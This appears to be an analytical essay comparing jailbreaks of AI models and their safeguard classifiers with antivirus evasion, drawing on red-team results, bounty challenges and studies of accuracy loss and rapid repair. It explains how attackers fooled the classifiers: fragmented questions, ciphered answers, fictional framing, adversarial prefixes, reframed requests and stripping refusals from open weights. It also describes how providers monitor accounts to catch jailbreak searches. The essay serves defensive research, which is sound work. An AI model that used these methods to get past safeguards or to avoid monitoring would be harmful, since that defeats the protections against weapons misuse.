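In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic call a jailbreak universal only if it reliably gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a field. They use this definition because they want to prevent people with little scientific training from making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a person has to get through many steps, needs specific instructions for each, and cannot tell when an answer is wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of little use to them.

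Their test has four steps:

1. Write a fixed set of questions that the model should refuse, ten in this case.
2. Put the questions to a version of the model without refusal training, and list the key details in its answers.
3. Have another language model count how many of those details appear in an answer obtained with a jailbreak.
4. Count the question as answered if the score is at least half of the unrestricted model's average.

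A single jailbreak strategy had to work on all ten questions. The Cylance bypass, which worked on about 84% of files, would not have met that standard. Other testers use lower thresholds. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, for example, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

Results also depend on the choice of questions. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, four of the submitted jailbreaks worked on the hardest question and more than 30 worked on the easiest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The method covers attempts to get around cybersecurity safeguards.

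### Classifiers trained from written rules

Sharma and colleagues put two safeguard classifiers around Claude, Anthropic's language model. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the answer while Claude is writing it. Both are language models that the researchers retrained to score how harmful a text is.

Training starts from a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about what is forbidden and allowed. The rules on chemical weapons, for instance, forbid help with buying restricted chemicals but allow explanations of household ones. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for every category. The researchers then translate and rephrase these examples, recast some in the style of known jailbreaks, and have a model invent further attacks. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions. When a new threat appears, the researchers can edit the rules and generate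 new examples instead of collecting them.

For the first test, the researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated. The researchers estimated a total effort of about 4,700 hours, with a range of 3,200 to 7,400, but warned that this may be too high because it relies on participants' own reports.

None of the 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the unrestricted model's level of detail. Nine included answers to more than six. When the researchers required the full level of detail, no report included answers to more than five. The most successful attackers mainly exploited the scoring, either by making the questions harmless or by getting very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed details. One report seemed to succeed on every question,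 but only because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged an answer. An error in the surrounding software had also briefly produced a false winner in the 2020 evasion contest.

The best participant answered six of the ten questions in full detail across all reports. Sharma and colleagues use that figure in a simple model of a multi-step process. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer and partial answers are useless, the chance of detailed answers for all ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. The steps of a real process are not independent, and the researchers offer the model only as an illustration.

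The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. A second version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. The researchers tested it on thousands of automatically generated jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons, including kinds it was not trained on. Claude alone blocked 14% of them, and with the classifiers it blocked more than 95%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though the increase was larger for questions about chemistry. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

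### A week of public attacks

Automated tests only include attacks somebody has already thought of. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions in order. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question, and estimates that they spent about 3,700 hours in total.

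Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Anthropic considered another entrant's jailbreak borderline, because that attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the strategy for some of the other questions. The successful strategies mostly disguised the wording of a request or its answer, or set up a fictional scene.

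Anthropic points out that participants had two advantages over a real attacker. A grading program immediately showed them whether an answer was good enough, and the company did not update the classifiers during the week, as it could have in practice. Both points are fair, but Ashkenazy and Zini had similar advantages against Cylance's engine, and they also needed about a week.

### The 2026 successor

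*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that got past the two-classifier design in further testing. Some scattered a forbidden question through harmless material for the model to reassemble. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

These attacks made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce capability even less.

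Their main repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This caught more attacks but raised the cost of the safeguards by half, so they added a cheap first stage that checks everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to the better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, which reads the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes:

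$$p = \sigma(W^\top \psi + b)$$

Here $\psi$ is the list of internal numbers, $W$ holds the learned weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. Claude has already computed the inputs, so the probe adds almost no computation. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

Paid attackers tested each design with eight questions. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, meaning those that got the model to answer more than five of the eight with half the detail the unrestricted model gives.

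| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the oldest design got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work. One jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None did so against the final design in more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

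The last step clearly saved compute, but it may not have improved security. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a system as weak as the two-stage design would have had about a 50% chance of allowing at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. Even the oldest design would have had about a 12% chance. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paid attackers had found none for that design, so their failure to find any for the final design doesn't establish that none exist.

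The drop in refusals is also smaller than the fall from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare those two figures, but the earlier one came from a small sample. In their own comparison, the old design's refusal rate was 0.073%.

### How long experts need

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 advanced systems from several developers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards the institute examined.

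The testers looked for a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in each of two models released six months apart. Finding one took ten minutes for the first model, because a publicly known method still worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new method. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

Later findings from the institute complicate this trend. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's testers had got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The earlier test took slightly longer, at seven hours, but it covered a different subject, and the institute had found biological questions much harder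 to unlock than others.

Published safety results can also be misleading when a model is defended better on some subjects than on others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker warns that a new model can look very robust in its system card, the safety document its developer issues with it, and still be jailbroken quickly on subjects the developer defended less. The speaker also says that the newest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours.

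FAR.AI measured these differences in July 2026. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a test of four leading models, each against 1,000 randomly combined attacks and 500 that experts helped assemble. All the attacks used only publicly documented techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from random combinations | From expert-guided combinations | Cost of finding one |
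|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

The last two costs are what FAR.AI spent without finding anything. FAR.AI calls the test a floor because a model that passes has only resisted known techniques. An attacker with new ones might still succeed, as the institute's testers did against every system they examined. But the test shows that two companies had not protected their models against published attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the minimum standard FAR.AI published with the results consists entirely of defences other developers already use.

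The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. It attributes differences in resistance mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards.

### The case for the comparison

An antivirus engine resembles a safeguard classifier more than it resembles the language model behind the classifier. Both the engine and the classifier compare a learned score with a threshold, and an attacker has to lower that score while keeping the harmful part useful.

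The probe even has the same form as the spam filters that Lowd and Meek attacked, because it adds up weighted evidence. So does the final score in Cunningham and colleagues' system:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a score above 0, the probe gives +1 and the second classifier gives −2. The weighted average is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−2) = −0.35, so the exchange passes although the probe scored it as harmful. Incer and colleagues' rule for malware, which requires only one alarm, would have blocked it. Averaging was a reasonable choice because it stopped more attacks than either classifier alone at the same refusal rate, but it lets signs of harmlessness offset signs of harm.

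#### Harmless context

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite several studies in which long or randomly varied inputs weakened a language model's safeguards, an effect that looks like that of padding malware with harmless text. The attacks that beat the two-classifier design more closely resemble Ceschin and Botacin's carrier programs, because they hid the harmful content instead of outweighing it.

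The defences match as well. A scattered question eventually has to produce an answer, which the defender can watch, just like the behaviour of packed malware. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier gives a score $s_\tau$ after every token $\tau$ and stops the answer if

$$\max_{\tau \le T} s_\tau > t$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens so far and $t$ is the threshold. Nothing that Claude writes later can lower the highest score so far. Monotone detectors that watch a running program have the same property, and Sharma and colleagues found that training with this maximum improved the classifier's performance.

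#### Reuse by people without skill

Like Skylight's published strings, a universal jailbreak takes skill to find but little skill to reuse. For example, a publicly known method unlocked one model in ten minutes. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a new jailbreak, but that difficulty protects a system only until someone shares a jailbreak.

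FAR.AI also found that chosen combinations of jailbreak techniques worked better than random ones, as with additions to malware. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. The random combinations still did much better than random bytes added to malware, presumably because every technique in them was already an attack.

#### False alarms

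Safeguard classifiers, like antivirus engines, are under pressure to limit false alarms. Anthropic's prototype had a refusal rate of 44%, which the company had to reduce drastically before it could use the system.

Part of the reduction in refusals came from a longer list of permitted topics in the training rules. Cylance's network apparently learned from a similar correction that text from a game was strong evidence of harmlessness. A safeguard classifier might likewise give ordinary chemistry language too much weight as a sign that a request is harmless. Sharma and colleagues do not test for this directly, but their second version blocked most unfamiliar attacks despite its lower refusal rate, which suggests that any such problem is not severe.

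It is hard to tell how much the loosening weakened security. The strict prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks, while the system in the public challenge was broken after a similar effort. But that difference rests on only one or two successful attackers, who also faced fewer questions.

#### Patching

Anthropic can update its classifiers when it finds a weakness, as BlackBerry could after the Cylance bypass, and it says it could look for weaknesses by watching users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers. The exchange classifier was a more thorough repair than blocking known jailbreaks because it had information that the earlier classifier lacked. Attackers still found one universal jailbreak against it.

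A developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download cannot recall them, so it cannot patch the copies already downloaded. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users of such models can also easily remove the refusal training and switch off any separate classifiers.

### A decade of adversarial examples

Rando and colleagues, at Anthropic and ETH Zurich, place jailbreaks in the same line of research as spam filters and altered images. They regard this as bad news because, after more than a decade, researchers still haven't solved the clearly defined problem of small changes to images that fool classifiers. Researchers have also repeatedly overestimated their defences because their tests were too weak.

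Rando and colleagues argue that language models make this harder. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers ask another language model to judge, and that judge can be wrong or fooled. There is no natural limit on what an attacker may type, as there is on how far an image may change. Malware researchers already had this problem. Companies also change their models without notice, so researchers cannot repeat earlier tests.

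They also warn that later attacks defeated detectors that used a network's internal activations to identify altered images. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 system includes a probe that relies on the same kind of signal. They reduce the risk by combining the probe with a second classifier that makes different mistakes, but an attack designed against both would be a better test than any they report.

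Rando and colleagues also write that people still find stronger jailbreaks than automated methods do, a claim that has aged less well. FAR.AI's comparison of guided and random combinations supports it, but the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 automated technique produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

They also address two opposing views. Some researchers think jailbreaks are easier to prevent than altered images, because there are some answers a model should not give in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of innocent-looking questions. Others point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept this for typical attacks but see little improvement against the best ones. The institute's figures support both sides, since the best attack took 40 times as long to find on the newer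 model but worked about as well.

They advise studying smaller, exactly defined problems, such as jailbreaks limited to text of a fixed length. The additive attack on malware detectors is one such problem, and its exact definition made the monotone guarantee possible.

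## Where the comparison with jailbreaks breaks down

Adding game text to Mimikatz did not stop the program from working. But a language model generates its answer from the whole prompt, including the text that disguises the request, so a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard may still produce a wrong answer.

### Wrong answers

Few people can judge whether a bomb recipe would work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They told some models not to discuss biology or maths and trained others to refuse those subjects. For a third group they reworded school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safety training made it refuse. They then tried eight jailbreaks and measured how much accuracy each one cost:

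$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

BaseUtil is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly. JailUtil is the share that the jailbroken model answers correctly among the questions it agrees to answer, so refusals do not count as mistakes.

A mid-sized version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model, originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. Under an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until Llama complies, it lost 91% of that accuracy, leaving about 8% of answers correct. Filling the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers barely reduced accuracy, and neither did retraining the model. On the reworded problems, two rewriting attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between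 how often a jailbreak got an answer and how often the answer was right.

In one example, the jailbroken model explained every step of a calculation and arrived at 7 kilograms instead of 20. A reader who could not do the calculation would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Malware authors also break files when they alter them, but they can run a file to see whether it works. A novice following chemical instructions has no comparably easy way to test each step, which helps those defending against jailbreaks.

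The advantage seems to be shrinking. Nikolić and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that more capable models lost less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, they tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of biology questions. Haiku 4.5, the least capable, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could reason at length before answering.

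The choice of jailbreaks may explain much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used only jailbreaks that apply a fixed template, which excludes the rewriting attacks with the largest losses in 2025. Rewriting can drop part of the question, and a more capable model cannot recover what is missing. Most of their 28 jailbreaks put the question into a cipher, and more capable models are better at decoding. A skilled attacker would avoid methods with large losses, so the later figures are probably the better guide to the losses such an attacker would see. They may be too low for a novice, though, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of putting each question and kept the one with the best score, which requires already knowing the right answers.

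Small losses also add up over a long task. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and a jailbreak lowers the chance of each by 7.7%. The chance of getting all ten right falls to $0.923^{10}$, or about 45%, of what it would be with an unrestricted model. With a loss of 33.1% per answer, it falls to about 2%. Real steps are not independent, but Zhu and colleagues also found losses in a preliminary test on a task with many steps. Some of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%.

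Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. This automated technique from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute searches for text to put in front of a question so that the safeguard classifier lets it through. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the added text changes the classifier's verdict but doesn't affect the model, which answers the original question. If so, this is the closest counterpart to Skylight's strings, which also affected the detector and left the harmful part unchanged. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbroken models performing badly when they argue that a model is safe to release.

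### Searching under observation

Ashkenazy and Zini had Cylance's engine on their own computer, so BlackBerry could not see which files they tried. A company that runs a language model on its own servers receives every test prompt and knows which account sent it. The company can record these prompts, as PEberus did with rejected files, notice when someone sends many versions of one request, and close the account.

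This kind of monitoring is much more likely to catch the person who searches for a jailbreak than the people who reuse it. Suppose each blocked question has a one in 1,000 chance of attracting a reviewer's attention. Someone who needs 5,000 blocked questions to find a jailbreak has a 0.7% chance of going unnoticed, compared with 99% for someone who copies the finished jailbreak and has ten questions blocked. The company therefore has to catch the search or learn to recognise the jailbreak afterwards.

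A jailbreak prefix is easy to recognise if everybody uses the same text, just as a vendor can write a signature for a fixed block of added bytes. But Zhu and colleagues got 135 different prefixes from a single run of Boundary Point Jailbreaking and picked one at random for each question. They do not report whether a filter built from some of these prefixes would catch the others.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues also provides little evidence about how well monitoring works. They work at Anthropic and attacked their own company's classifiers, so they didn't have to worry about losing their accounts. An outsider who ran the same search might have attracted attention long before it finished.

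Two points weaken the claim that hosting changes everything. First, attackers can practise elsewhere, as the winners of the 2020 evasion contest did before they sent their files to PEberus. They could likewise practise on a safeguard classifier that anyone can download, although researchers would have to measure how well such attacks transfer for each system. Second, antivirus vendors can also run their models on servers, as Microsoft does with its monotone models, and would gain the same advantage.

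Observation therefore favours the defender of a hosted model, but an attacker with an open-weight model is better off than Skylight was. Skylight could study Cylance's engine but could not change the copy on a victim's computer, whereas someone who downloads a language model can retrain it. Nikolić and colleagues retrained Llama on ordinary questions and answers. It lost its trained refusals, so a universal jailbreak was no longer needed, and it kept most of its accuracy.

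Open-weight models also limit how much protection a company can provide by hosting its model. In June 2026 Amazon reported a way to make Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public model, look for security holes in code that its safeguards should have stopped it from examining. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, the same request worked on less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, apparently in tests that Anthropic ran. Monitoring accounts only helps with abilities that an attacker cannot get from a model on a private computer.

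### Reading the answer

A classifier that checks a model's answers gives the defender a second chance to catch a disguised request, much as behaviour monitoring does with packed malware.

Behaviour monitoring is a stronger defence against malware than output classifiers are against jailbreaks, because it observes the harmful act. Text does its harm later, when somebody uses it where the developer cannot see. A classifier that reads a model's answer judges its contents, much as a static detector judges a file, and the attacker can ask the model to disguise them. Ransomware has much less room to disguise what it does, because it has to encrypt the victim's files.

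Disguising an answer, however, makes it worse. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues, which found that models reason poorly when they have to write their reasoning in a cipher, even one they can translate accurately. A defender who reads answers therefore benefits more than the detection rate shows, because this pushes attackers towards methods that give them worse information.

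Zhu and colleagues measured both effects for the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers. The classifier in this test received each question together with its answer.

| Jailbreak | Exchanges the classifier let through | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 92–100% | under 5% |
| Next best attack | 84% on two of the three models | 10–14% |
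| Complex ciphers | 52–92% | about a third |
| Most of the others | close to none | varied |

The middle column is based on 25 harmful questions, so 92% means 23 of them. It counts every exchange the classifier did not block, which would include any in which the model refused. The accuracy figures come from harmless biology questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume the losses would be similar on harmful ones.

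Boundary Point Jailbreaking bypassed a classifier that could see the answer. This may be because a classifier that reads the question and answer together also reads any text the attacker adds before the question, and that text can influence its verdict on the answer. A classifier that reads only the output would not see the added text, but it would miss answers that look harmless without the question, which is why Cunningham and colleagues moved away from that design. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the two designs against this attack, so it is unclear which weakness matters more.

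Checking answers also takes time. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume that a company can identify harmful answers only after sending them, because users expect to see text as the model writes it and a thorough check may be too slow or expensive. Anthropic has since built classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing it. Slower checks, such as human review, still come too late to stop the first answer, but they can provide examples for the next repair.

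On balance this difference favours the defender, although antivirus vendors have the same kind of advantage in behaviour monitoring.

### When context changes what a request means

The monotone guarantee relies on the fact that adding harmless content to a file does not make its malicious part any less malicious. Gimenez and colleagues trace the idea to the fact that adding content to a program is easier than removing signs of malware.

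In language, removing the suspicious part is often as easy as adding harmless text. Techzine reports that Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by presenting a security exercise as a request to fix some code. They replaced the suspicious wording, whereas a good-word attack would have outweighed it with harmless wording. A rule that additions can never lower the score does not protect against replacement.

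The request also may not have been harmful. Repairing a program and attacking it both start with finding a flaw, and the difference lies in who owns the code and what they do next. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* calls the behaviour a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work. Anthropic has an interest in that reading, but Techzine also considered the jailbreak minor. Context can rightly change a verdict in either direction, so a classifier that ignored it would misjudge many ordinary requests.

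#### Scoring passages separately

A partial equivalent of monotone scoring is to split a conversation into passages, score each one separately, and keep the highest score. Padding a forbidden request with pages of harmless text would then not lower the conversation's score. Herzog and colleagues base their Android detector on the same assumption, known as multiple-instance learning, that a collection is positive if at least one item in it is.

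For language this assumption fails when no single passage is harmful. An attacker can spread a question over several harmless-looking pieces, as the attacks on Anthropic's two-classifier design did. The detector of Herzog and colleagues suggests an improvement, because it keeps a separate maximum for each of many kinds of evidence and only then combines them. Applied to passages $p_i$, the rule would be

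$$r_j = \max_i v_j(p_i), \qquad s = \sum_j w_j\, r_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

where $v_j(p_i)$ measures how much evidence of kind $j$ a passage contains.

Suppose a classifier scores each passage of a conversation for two kinds of evidence, a dangerous subject and a request for practical instructions. It takes the highest score for each kind, adds the two with a weight of 1 each, and flags the conversation if the total reaches 1.5. One passage discusses a poison and scores 0.8 and 0.1. Another asks for step-by-step instructions and scores 0.1 and 0.9. Their separate totals, 0.9 and 1.0, are below the threshold, but the two highest scores add up to 1.7, so the classifier flags the conversation. Adding more text cannot lower that total.

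But a student who asks about the history of a poison and later asks for a step-by-step bread recipe gets the same score of 1.7. The classifier would have to read the passages together to tell the two conversations apart, and then an added passage could again change the meaning of the others.

Long conversations make false alarms more likely even without such coincidences. If each passage has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a conversation of 100 passages has a 9.5% chance of at least one. To keep the rate for the whole conversation at 0.1%, the classifier would need a rate of about 0.001% per passage, and a threshold that strict would miss more harmful passages.

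Anthropic's classifiers already keep the highest score so far while Claude writes an answer, but they calculate each score from all the text up to that point. Harmless text at the beginning could still lower every later score.

Users noticed Anthropic's strict settings. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the system hand the conversation to a less capable model, although the same question got a normal answer soon afterwards. Anthropic later spent several weeks rewriting the rules it uses to train the classifier, describing permitted uses of biology in more detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the retrained classifier allows more harmless questions and still generally triggers on harmful ones and on research with both harmless and harmful uses.

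Malware has some of this ambiguity too, since backup software and ransomware both encrypt files. Herzog and colleagues point out that a list of an app's features leaves out how they connect, such as which function calls which, so a dangerous combination can look the same as a harmless one. They accept the resulting errors in exchange for a guarantee. Gimenez and colleagues' second proposition implies that a robust safeguard classifier, if one existed, would be monotone on some set of features. To withstand rewording, a suitable feature would have to capture what the person is really asking for, and nobody knows how to compute that reliably, which favours the attacker.

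### One success and the speed of repair

Rapid repair is valuable when many attackers each do limited damage. The harm before a repair is roughly the number of successes per day, times the harm from each, times the number of days. If criminals used a bypass 200 times a day and each use caused $5,000 in losses, repairing it in three days instead of 30 would prevent $27 million of the $30 million in losses. If one person could get everything needed to cause a catastrophe in a single afternoon, a repair three days later would be too late to prevent it.

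Peng and colleagues tested how well a company could repair a safeguard after seeing very few attacks. They took six published jailbreaking strategies and three language models, each protected by a classifier that reads only the input. After showing the defender one successful example of each strategy, they did the following:

1. Have a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests.
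2. Retrain the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary questions.
3. Adjust the threshold so that the system refuses about as many ordinary questions as before.
4. Attack again with the same strategies and with variants that the defender has not seen.

The success rate of the familiar strategies fell by a factor of more than 240, and that of the unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. Much of this drop came from the imitations. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without them and about 1.3% with all of them.

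Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, which resemble antivirus signatures. Rules written from one example of each strategy cut the success rate of familiar attacks more than fifteenfold but did considerably worse on the variants, a weakness they share with malware signatures.

Retraining once worked far better for Peng and colleagues than it did against some of the malware tested by Jurečková and colleagues. But the attacker in Jurečková's experiments searched for new weaknesses after every repair, whereas Peng and colleagues chose their variants in advance. They warn that attackers who know how a company responds may design attacks around that response, so the factor of 15 is probably too optimistic for a determined opponent.

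Later work shows how much the type of attack matters. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that learned to block most new jailbreaks in a median of two training updates, although the hardest took up to 38 and some complex attacks still succeeded more often. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a classifier that its operator retrains whenever real traffic reveals a new threat, releasing a new version only if it scores at least 95 on that threat. Its score on one kind of political misinformation rose from about 22 to 99 in two rounds. In the same comparison, AdaptiveGuard did well on new jailbreaks but scored only about 19 on this misinformation. Learning to recognise a new disguise for familiar content seems easier than learning a new kind of forbidden content. These figures exclude the time taken to notice the threat.

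The repair of Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long such a repair takes. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic suspended the model for all users after the US government imposed export controls over Amazon's finding. The model returned about three weeks later with a retrained classifier, which Anthropic claims blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The three weeks included talks with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time.

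BlackBerry announced its server-side fix for Cylance sooner, but the home edition stayed vulnerable for weeks. Anthropic could withdraw its model from everyone at once and later protect everyone with one update, which no vendor can do with software on customers' computers. Faster repair gives the defender of a hosted model an advantage against common misuse, where there are many attackers and each success does modest harm.

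For the rarest and worst misuse, the difference between jailbreaks and antivirus bypasses favours the attacker. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response may not be enough on its own if a single answer can cause great harm. Such misuse may also have few attackers, which gives the AI company fewer examples to learn from, and the first example it sees could be the attack that succeeds. Antivirus vendors seldom face this problem, because an organisation that loses some files to ransomware may be able to restore them from backups.

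The number of answers an attacker needs matters because each extra question gives the company another chance to notice. Peng and colleagues add that an attacker who first tries a jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model swear, may reveal the jailbreak before using it for anything serious. An expert who needs only one piece of information would give the company far less warning.

Companies can also pay people to find jailbreaks first. This does uncover weaknesses, as many of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested came from Anthropic's bounty programme. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it expects someone to eventually find universal jailbreaks for its newest models too. Whether the company hears about them in time depends on who finds them. Even Skylight, which meant no harm, published its bypass before telling Cylance.
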